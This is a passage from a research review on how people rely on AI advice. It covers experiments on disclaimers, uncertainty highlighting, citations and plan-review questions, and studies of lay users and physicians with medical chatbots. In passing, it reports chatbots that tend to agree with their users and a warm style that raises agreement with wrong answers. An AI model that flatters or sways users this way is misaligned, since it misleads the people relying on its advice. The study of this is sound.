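- You have reasons of your own that the AI probably did not consider.

The film questions met the first condition, but participants could not easily tell that they did. The fourth condition was easier to recognise. Someone who remembered seeing red and white shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham* had a good reason to doubt an AI that called them yellow. The fall in correct answers suggests that some people followed the AI despite such memories. But Marcoccia and colleagues did not collect answers before showing the advice, so they can't say how sure people were of those memories.

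## Warnings, citations and other attempts to reduce overreliance

Developers and researchers have tried to make people more careful with AI advice by adding warnings, colouring doubtful passages, linking to sources and asking them a question before they can go on. A good remedy reduces how often people follow wrong advice without much reducing how often they follow right advice. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have only become more cautious, which lowers their accuracy when the AI is usually right.

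### A disclaimer, highlighting and a hidden answer

The experiment with the jar of chickpeas tested three such remedies. Besides estimating the contents of two jars, participants answered two LSAT reasoning questions. Bo and colleagues gave one group GPT-4o's ordinary advice, which was a recommended answer with the reasoning behind it. The other three groups saw altered versions:

- The disclaimer group saw the same advice with a sentence at the end reminding them to verify it. The aim was to interrupt the habit of simply accepting an answer.
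- The highlighting group saw the same advice with some words in pink or red, to draw attention to places where the model was unsure. Red meant that GPT-4o had given that piece of text a probability below about 37%, and pink meant below about 61%.
- The hidden-answer group saw the reasoning but not the conclusion, so they had to follow the argument to find out what GPT-4o recommended. With the jars, this meant doing the last calculation themselves.

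This table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

| | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three remedies, although the drop with the disclaimer was just short of statistical significance. With highlighting and the hidden answer, they also seem to have followed correct advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance.

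If the figures are accurate, hiding the answer cost 8 right answers for every 100 times that right advice contradicted a participant. It prevented 19 switches for every 100 times that wrong advice did. That is worth doing only if the AI is right in fewer than about 70% of disagreements:

19 ÷ (19 + 8) = 0.70

For highlighting, the same calculation gives 56%. The true thresholds are lower, because LSAT questions have five options and someone who rejects wrong advice often keeps a different wrong answer.

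The disclaimer did best, and it was the only remedy that significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance. This measure, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice, rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (*p* = 0.04). But the evidence is weak. The paper's *p*-values appear to be one-sided, since they are close to 0.5 for some pairs of nearly equal rates, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The researchers also made a dozen such comparisons, so one could easily look significant by chance. With about 170 disagreements in each group, the 17-point gain in discernment has a margin of error of roughly 20 points.

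The results from the jar task give more reason for doubt. In this task, advice counts as right if it is better than the participant's own estimate, and as followed if the participant moves more than halfway towards it.

| | Followed a better estimate | Followed a worse estimate | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
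| Hidden answer | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On this task, the disclaimer mostly made people more cautious. The hidden answer did much worse, because many people apparently didn't bother with the arithmetic and ignored good estimates along with bad ones. (The paper reports the fall from 80% to 45% as not significant. That is probably an error, since it reports a smaller fall, on a looser definition of following, as highly significant.)

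Highlighting had a clearer effect on whether people adopted an estimate outright. The share who did so fell from 47% to 30% when the estimate was better than their own, and from 32% to 23% when it was worse. People seem to have hedged by moving only partway toward the estimate, even when they should have adopted it.

This kind of highlighting can mark a word as uncertain because its probability is low, even when the model gives the claim itself a high probability. For example, a model that could equally well write "roughly" or "about" may give each word a probability near 50% but give the number that follows a much higher one. Participants saw a note saying that the colours meant uncertainty, but it didn't explain how the researchers had measured it.

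None of the remedies significantly changed final accuracy on either task. Across all groups, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right before the advice and 46.1% after it. They would have got 62.1% right if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or GPT-4o had it, so a remedy could have raised accuracy well above 46.1%.

The effects on confidence were just as inconsistent, and no remedy improved calibration on both tasks. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more after bad choices than after good ones. This was clear in the highlighting group, although highlighting should have the opposite effect. In the disclaimer group, people who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right, as they should. On the jar task, only the hidden-answer group gained more confidence after good choices than after bad ones.

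The experiment may overstate how much a disclaimer would do in ordinary use. Participants saw it only four times, whereas regular chatbot users may see a similar warning every day and stop noticing it. On the other hand, a warning might do more for people who haven't already had to give their own answer.

### Links and coloured text in AI search

A link to a source lets readers check a claim, but it can also reassure people who never open it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested how links and other additions affected trust among 4,927 adults in the United States. Participants read answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answers were. The answers came from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and their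 wording was the same in every group.

Links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They also made people slightly more willing to share the answer with a friend. Presenting the same text as an ordinary search result instead of an AI's answer raised trust by 0.04 points, but that difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter test.

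The researchers also made altered versions of seven answers, replacing one link in each with a broken link (five answers) or a link to an irrelevant page (two answers). Each participant in the links group saw three of these altered answers. A bad link lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance.

Li and Aral conclude that even invalid or invented links increase trust. But they changed only one link in each answer, so their experiment shows only that one bad link did not noticeably reduce trust in an answer. It does not show how people would react if every link were bad.

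Few participants were likely to notice the broken links anyway, because they could only tell that a link was broken by opening it. Compared with the group that saw no links, the links group made about one extra click for every three answers they read and spent about six seconds longer on each answer.

Two of Google's answers contained real mistakes, which makes them more informative than the altered links. The answer about fighting inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about fighting deflation. Links still significantly raised people's trust in it. The answer about vaccines misreported an age range from its source, and links made no significant difference to people's trust in it. Two answers are too few to show how links affect trust in wrong answers generally, but in the first, a citation made a mistake more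 credible even though the source's title should have alerted readers to it.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that links reduced reliance on wrong answers, because most of the links in their study led to accurate pages. Li and Aral also measured trust rather than reliance, so their experiment can't show how often people followed right advice compared with wrong advice.

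Their version of highlighting used evidence from the web instead of the model's probabilities. It highlighted statements in green when Google Search had supposedly found similar content, and in orange when it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlighting than when it had both colours.

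The experiment didn't test the paper's claim that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, because no group saw only the green, high-confidence highlights. The orange highlights may explain the whole drop in trust. That drop may even have been appropriate, since the researchers used orange for claims on which they had found conflicting evidence. To find out, they would have had to ask participants about the highlighted claims separately from the rest of the answer.

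Trust also changed in response to information unrelated to accuracy. Some participants read that a certain percentage of users, which the researchers had drawn at random, had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was between 5% and 35% than when it was between 65% and 95%. An explanation of how AI search works, including its limitations, had no detectable effect.

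### Making people think before accepting a plan

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can go on. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where a checklist or required pause can stop someone from acting on a first impression. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied it to the plans some AI tools show users, which list the steps the AI will take to complete a task.

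Their 214 participants each reviewed five pieces of AI-assisted writing, such as an analysis of product reviews and a tidied set of council minutes. Each came with the plan that the AI had followed. Three of the plans contained a planted mistake, which carried over into the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. After a first look, participants had to do one of the following before giving their final verdict:

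- click a button marked "Proceed"
- pick a step and identify an assumption the AI had made in choosing it
- pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed
- answer both the assumption question and the what-if question

The researchers counted written feedback that accepted flawed work as overreliance, and feedback that rejected sound work as underreliance. Both were lowest in the group that answered only the assumption question, but the only significant difference was that this group overrelied less than the what-if group. It did not do significantly better than the group that just clicked "Proceed", which is the most important comparison for deciding whether to add a question at all. Ghosh and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the assumption question reduced overreliance.

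A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, makes the results harder to interpret. It covers correct verdicts on flawed and sound work together:

| | Correct verdicts, as the paper reports them | If the model predicted mistakes instead |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption question | 33% | 67% |
| Both questions | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 52% | 48% |
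| What-if question | 58% | 42% |

The reported column ranks the groups in the opposite order from the unadjusted results, in which the assumption group was the most accurate and the what-if group the least. The paper describes the two analyses as consistent, which they would be if someone had accidentally coded mistakes as correct verdicts, as in the last column. The same error would explain why the statistical model makes the flawed work look easier to judge than the sound work, although participants did worse on the flawed work.

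If this is what happened, asking about assumptions may help a lot. But the paper's tests comparing the assumption question with no question also give conflicting results (*p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.33). Until the researchers resolve the conflict, the experiment gives little reason to prefer the question to a plain button.

The what-if question may have been less useful because people can imagine a different plan without noticing what is wrong with the present one, while looking for assumptions leads them more directly to the mistake. One interview participant realised while answering the assumption question that the AI had assumed it had information nobody had given it.

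### How often people question answers in real conversations

People who already question chatbots may need fewer reminders to do so. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin analysed, users visibly questioned the chatbot in 28.7% of their replies to checkable answers. Among conversations with at least five such replies, however, the most sceptical tenth had a rate above 70%. These highly sceptical conversations were more common when people had asked for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%).

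Users often had little to check. About 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The program that detected these appeals made mistakes, and a rough correction would lower the first figure to about 21%. The records also omit some links that users saw on screen, so the second figure may be too low. An answer that only mentions "research" can still sound well supported, even though the reader has no source to open.

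Some of the remedies from the experiments also appear naturally in these conversations. Relative to how often they carried on, users asked for support about 1.5 times as often after an answer with a disclaimer as after one without, and disputed the answer about 1.7 times as often. For expressions of uncertainty, the figures were only 1.10 and 1.04. These comparisons adjust for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, but they can't show that the wording caused these reactions, because a chatbot may add disclaimers to the kind of answer that users would have questioned anyway.

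These records don't show whether users checked an answer outside the chat, and the analysis excludes every answer the user didn't reply to. Those users may have left to consult a lawyer or been completely satisfied. The checks that do appear in the chat aren't necessarily good ones. Asking "Are you sure?" only sends the question back to the system that gave the answer, and a user who disputes an answer may be wrong.

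The 28.7% figure is also somewhat uncertain because an LLM sorted the replies. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "request for support" labels and 92% of its "dispute" labels, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed. About two-thirds of the replies also came from conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, which may not be typical.

### Whether the effort is worth it

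Checking an AI's answers takes time, and it catches more mistakes when the AI is wrong more often. Suppose that checking an answer takes one minute and catches half of all mistakes. If the AI is wrong half the time, as in many experiments, checking will catch an average of one mistake every four minutes. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, it will catch one every 40 minutes. That may be worth the time for advice on a contract or a pension, but hardly for a film recommendation. Experiments that plant many errors therefore make remedies look more worthwhile than they would be with an accurate chatbot.

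More effort doesn't reliably bring better judgment. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the disclaimer added little time. Hiding the answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice about the jars, relative to their time on the first estimate, but it removed their discernment on that task. Answering two questions about an AI's plan was also more mentally demanding than answering only the assumption question, and there was no sign that it led to better results.

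Users' opinions are a poor guide to which remedies work. Ghosh and colleagues found that people rated the pair of questions more helpful than either question alone. They also describe an earlier experiment in which the steps that reduced overreliance most were often frustrating to users. Participants in the LSAT and jar experiment rated the advice less helpful when it came with any of the three remedies, including the disclaimer. A developer who chose features by user satisfaction might therefore remove an effective warning or keep an ineffective question.

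Of the remedies a chatbot could easily include, links to accurate sources have the best evidence. The links raised discernment by about 16 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The disclaimer's gain was about as large on the LSAT questions but only 2 points with the jars. Highlighting produced gains of 4 points on the LSAT questions and 3 points with the jars, too little to distinguish from chance.

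Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback produced the largest gain, raising discernment by about 27 points. A chatbot can't offer that in ordinary use because it would already need the right answer. Chatbots can provide links, but people often ignore them. Links that open at the relevant sentence would make checking quicker and might lead more people to do it.

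## Whether the findings hold for members of the public with health questions

Most experiments so far used quizzes, puzzles, investments or moral dilemmas. The more closely these tasks resemble health questions, the better their results should carry over, but the two differ in at least five ways that could matter.

### What would have to match

| | Typical non-medical experiment | Person with a health question |
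|---|---|---|
| What the user knows | Often enough to get about half the questions right | Their own symptoms, but usually little medicine |
| How often the advice is wrong | Often half the time, because the researchers arrange it | Depends on the model, the question and how the user asks it |
| What a mistake costs | Pennies or nothing | Anything from a wasted appointment to a life |
| When the truth comes out | Within seconds, or never | Days to years later, if at all |
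| Who gives the AI the facts | Usually the researchers | The user |

The difference in knowledge should make wrong advice harder to spot. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on self-diagnosis with AI, points out that lay people aren't trained to weigh one possible diagnosis against another, so they have little independent basis for checking what an AI tells them. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, right answers were easier to argue for than wrong ones only when people already felt fairly sure, and people with unexplained symptoms often won't feel sure.

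It is hard to give a single error rate for medical chatbots. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of how well OpenAI's health product judged the urgency of 60 written cases. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on the test's exam-style format, which it compares with messages written the way patients write.

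Higher stakes could make people more careful. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them how they had done, they became much better at telling good advice from bad. But patients rarely get feedback that clear, and some of it is misleading. For example, a cold gets better whatever the chatbot recommended, so bad advice can seem to have worked.

The last row of the table may matter most, because the model received a complete question in nearly all the earlier experiments. A patient has to decide which symptoms to mention, and much of a doctor's skill lies in asking about the rest. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The details a patient includes can also mislead a model. In the ChatGPT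 Health test, when the message said that friends or family had played down the symptoms, the model's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care.

### Ten scenarios and three models

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user has to supply the facts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

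The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine that they had the symptoms. Each person dealt with up to two scenarios and answered two questions about each:

- which service they needed, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance
- which medical conditions they had considered in making that choice

Some participants had to consult one of three LLMs: GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. An answer to the second question counted as right if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

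The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same two questions. The last column shows how often the models mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

| | Right level of care, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, model in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
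| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the LLMs did much worse at naming conditions than the models did alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, whichever model they used.

The control group did about as well as the LLM users at choosing the level of care, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of LLM users named one, about 47% of the control group did. Some of this lead could have come from writing longer lists, because the scoring did not penalise wrong conditions.

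Adam Mahdi, who runs the Oxford laboratory that did the study, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it" (*Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*). That describes the results for naming conditions well, but it is less accurate for choosing the level of care, which matters more to a patient's safety. Working alone, the models chose the right level only 56.3% of the time on average, compared with 43.0% for participants across all four groups. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people who used it. Better conversations could have helped participants choose the level of care only to a limited extent, because the models often chose the wrong one on their own.

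### Where the right answers were lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone and about 69% of the time in conversation with users, while the users themselves named one less than 34.5% of the time. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points between the models alone and the models in conversation, and by at least another 34 between the models in conversation and their users.

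The earlier loss occurred partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be.

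The models made mistakes of their own. In two conversations, a model gave a correct response and then added wrong suggestions when the user supplied more detail. In another, it recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although the participants were in the UK. The most worrying example involved two people who described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

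Some of this loss probably has little to do with human failings. When the researchers told GPT-4o to play the patient, using simple language and short messages, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. That was much better than the real participants but still far below the 94.9% for the models working alone. Those models also had an easier task, because the researchers asked them directly for all the relevant conditions, and a longer list is more likely to include a right one.

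The later loss occurred when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers. Users therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Under this scoring, a user who trusted the model completely and copied down every condition it mentioned would have included a relevant one about 69% of the time, twice as often as these users did. Their problem was therefore quite different from simply trusting the AI too much.

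Overreliance may still have been part of the problem. More than 60% of the conditions users listed were not on the doctors' list, and the study doesn't report how many of those came from the model. One participant said they made a decision because the AI had seemed "pretty confident", but another held back information to test the model's suggestions.

Participants also had less reason to be careful than real patients, because they weren't ill and the researchers paid everyone the same £2.25. Real patients can describe how they feel instead of summarising a text, although a text does list the symptoms that matter.

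The experiment took place in 2024, and newer models might ask better questions, but higher exam scores would not show that they do. Bean and colleagues tested their three models on medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

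### Poor answers that read like a doctor's

Bean and colleagues' participants had to prompt the model for advice themselves, whereas Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed people finished answers. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's medical questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". By the researchers' criteria, 56% of the AI answers had high accuracy and 44% had low.

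In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with an answer from a doctor or the AI, without knowing which. They imagined being the patient and rated the answers, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
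| Willingness to follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People judged the low-accuracy answers valid only 8 percentage points less often than the high-accuracy ones, so they told the two apart about as poorly as people did in many of the non-medical experiments. They were also about as willing to follow low-accuracy answers as doctors' answers.

The title's claim that people "over trust" AI answers is harder to support, because answers in the "low accuracy" category were not necessarily wrong. An answer that one physician called accurate and three called "maybe" accurate went into that category. The physicians' accuracy ratings also don't measure how much harm an answer could do.

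The doctors' answers were not a high standard either. They were short replies on a website, and some were hard to read. One, about taping fingers for American football, had several typing errors, including a warning that the tape could "gt a tight ring". Six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source and found no significant difference in accuracy. Lay readers who rated the two about equally may therefore have been largely right, even if they were poor at telling the AI's better answers from its worse ones.

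In another experiment, 100 people saw answers randomly labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by an AI. The labels had little effect overall, although people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they were labelled as a doctor's. This resembles Meincke and colleagues' result for moral advice, where the source mattered less once people could read the answer. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found experiments in which people said they were less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. But according to the review, this evidence rests largely on intentions, and in the investment experiments people who preferred a human adviser used the AI's advice anyway.

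### Tone, warnings and a button for checking

A chatbot can also make a false medical claim more credible by sounding more like a person. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy.

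People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar found that the added conversation made people less likely to think of it as a mechanical system that can't use judgment or recognise emotions, and they think this is why trust rose.

Yazan (2026) reports a related effect outside medicine. In an experiment on searching for information, a warm conversational style indirectly increased reliance by making people agree with the chatbot more when it was wrong. This is a better comparison than the experiments on persuasive explanations because it tested a friendly tone rather than stronger arguments.

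Liao and Sundar's experiment used only false information, so it can't show whether a conversational style also makes people trust true information more. If it does, the style could help people whose chatbot is usually right. Participants also rated what they read but did not act on it, so the experiment can't show whether people who find a claim about ginger somewhat more credible would go as far as refusing chemotherapy.

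The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check the information. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before going on, some could choose whether to click one, and the rest saw neither. According to McVerry's (2026) university news report, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked, compared with 39% who opened a link in Kim and colleagues' experiment. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the group that had to click offers a fairer test of whether checking itself reduces trust.

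Longer warnings lower trust in medical chatbots. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 500 people. One group saw only an ordinary disclaimer. The other groups read a series of cards about the risks of LLMs, each shown for at least five seconds, and said how important each risk was and whether they already knew about it. These groups trusted LLMs less for health information than the disclaimer group did (*d* = −0.45), and cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

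The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM. People who knew more about AI were more confident, while those who disliked analytical thinking were less confident. A warning may therefore persuade people that chatbots are risky without helping them decide whether to believe a particular answer about their health. Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people made better decisions, so some may have decided better without feeling more confident.

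### Health advice compared with other personal advice

Comparing medical and non-medical experiments is difficult because they usually differ in many ways. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct comparison because it covered both kinds of advice in one study. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Participants chose to discuss their health, career or relationships, and most then discussed that topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group talked about hobbies and interests instead.

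Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rates differed somewhat by topic:

| Topic of conversation | Said they had followed the advice |
|---|---|
| Health | 73.0% |
| Relationships | 70.5% |
| Careers | 64.8% |

Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. (All three rates are below the overall 75.6%, so the two analyses must have counted people differently. An LLM sorted the conversations by topic, and the comparison of topics covered 1,698 people.)

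These results give no sign that people are especially wary of health advice from a chatbot. But because participants chose their own topic, the results can't show that people follow medical advice more readily than other advice. People who chose health may have been more willing to use AI for it, or more ready to make a change. Health advice may also have been easier to act on, since someone can start taking walks the same day, while changing careers may take longer than three weeks.

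High stakes did not seem to deter people from following the advice. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it, and the rate was not clearly related to how consequential, irreversible or time-consuming the advice was. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people fail to adjust their reliance to the possible consequences. That would be a problem if the advice were often bad, but only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the researchers filtered out anything their software flagged as harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen a potentially harmful message. Following high-stakes advice may be sensible when the advice is to see a doctor.

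The study did not test whether the advice was correct, so it measured how often people said they followed advice, but not whether they could tell good advice from bad. Its closest measure of whether the advice helped was well-being. At the follow-up, well-being was no higher among people who had discussed a personal problem than among those who had talked about hobbies.

It also relied on people's own reports. Some may have exaggerated to please the researchers, and others may have counted something they had already planned to do as following the advice. If GPT-4o tended to agree with its users, as the chatbot in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment did, many people could truthfully have said they followed its advice without having changed their plans.

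### Which findings carry over

People also struggle to tell good advice from poor advice on health questions, as shown by the ratings in Shekar and colleagues' study and the medical conditions that participants chose in Bean and colleagues' study. We would expect this finding to carry over more than the others, since patients usually know less about medicine than quiz players know about quiz questions. Source labels again have a modest effect, and people again tend not to check the advice, though the medical evidence for both is thinner.

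The persuasive effect of conversation carries over less clearly. In the persuasion experiments, a chatbot that argued for one answer persuaded many people. Bean and colleagues' models did not argue for an answer, and typically listed two or more possible conditions for the user to choose from. People may follow an LLM too readily when it gives one confident recommendation and make poor use of it when it gives a list. If so, making a medical chatbot more decisive could help people use its advice, but its mistakes would then do more harm.

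These health experiments left several other findings untested. None of them gave people repeated advice with feedback, so they can't show whether patients learn to distrust a chatbot with a bad record. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that patients would struggle to learn this without being told the right diagnosis. The experiments also didn't test whether people pay more attention to a chatbot's answers when it sometimes declines to answer, or whether explanations make people follow right and wrong medical advice alike.

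The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who are actually ill. Luettgau and colleagues' participants discussed their own lives, but the researchers did not recruit patients or check the advice against a diagnosis. Bean and colleagues could check the answers because their patients were imaginary. To measure discernment among real patients, researchers would have to record what the patients told a chatbot, what it advised and what they did, then compare the advice with the doctors' eventual diagnosis.

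## Whether the findings hold for doctors

Doctors know more medicine than their patients, so they should be better at spotting bad medical advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who had the right answer were harder to mislead when they felt sure of it, and doctors should be both right and sure more often than someone looking up their own symptoms. Expertise seems to help, but doctors still give up some right answers when an AI contradicts them, and they ignore a good deal of correct advice.

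### Right answers gained and lost

Chanda and colleagues tested 46 physicians from 21 countries who treat skin conditions. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw the answer and cited passages from CORA, an LLM system that searches medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers never told them whether CORA was right.

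Across 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The last two rows of this table follow from the paper's totals:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

These counts give a RAIR of 64.3% (110 ÷ 171) and an RSR of 64.6% (31 ÷ 48), so physicians gave up their own answer in 64% of the cases where only CORA was right and in 35% of the cases where only they were right.

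Participants lost more right answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. They kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA was right, and gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA was wrong. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so they would have scored higher by copying it every time, though they had little way of knowing that.

No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement could have come from taking a second look. The last row of the table suggests that a second look did little by itself, because no physician found the right answer when their first answer and CORA's were both wrong. However, CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged them from looking.

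*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists barely used an AI's advice. The researchers asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 images of skin lesions from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then showed them an AI's rating and let them change their own. The researchers described the AI as an image classifier, not an LLM, and said it was 80% accurate. It gave no reasons for its ratings, which were deliberately wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

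The dermatologists' accuracy rose only from 64% to 65%, when copying the AI would have given them 79%. RAIR was 139 ÷ 1,384 = 10.0%, and RSR was 487 ÷ 569 = 85.6%. These sum to less than 100%, so by this measure the dermatologists showed no ability to tell right advice from wrong. The scoring may partly explain this result, because it counted any rating near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist could lose a right answer just by becoming less sure, but one who had called a malignant lesion benign had to cross the whole middle of the scale to gain one. On average, the dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating, and slightly further when it was right.

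This is underreliance, as in the University of Milano-Bicocca experiments. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment were much more willing to change their minds, perhaps because they had passages to read. But the two experiments also differed in the task and the scoring, so it's hard to know whether the passages were the reason.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Trust explained only about 6% of the variation in how far they moved towards its advice. (The paper gives 24% for RAIR and 21% for RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. It seems to have reported correlations as shares of variation.) More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, and lower trust was associated with following less of its advice, right or wrong. Experience seems to have made them more cautious about the AI's advice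 in general without making them better at telling when it was right.

### Deliberate errors in the advice

Only 48 of the 736 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study tested whether a physician would give up a right answer for a wrong one. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors to test this more often. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

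Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average.

Qazi and colleagues attribute the drop to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But every physician had access to AI recommendations, so we can't tell how far the errors lowered scores below what physicians would have managed alone. Much of the drop could come from missing out on correct recommendations. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people scored about 40 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, but only 14 points lower than people with no chatbot.

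Twenty hours of training wasn't enough to stop physicians in the trial from doing worse when the AI's advice was wrong. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

A more specific warning may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three different LLMs. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

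Unlike a general disclaimer, such a traffic light shows a doctor which recommendations to doubt. But the physicians may not have become better at judging advice themselves, since they could have improved by relying on the three LLMs' ratings. They also saw both kinds of information together, so it's unclear from the trial which one helped.

### Citations

Chanda and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on citations. They separated the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

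| | Physician saw support in a passage | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

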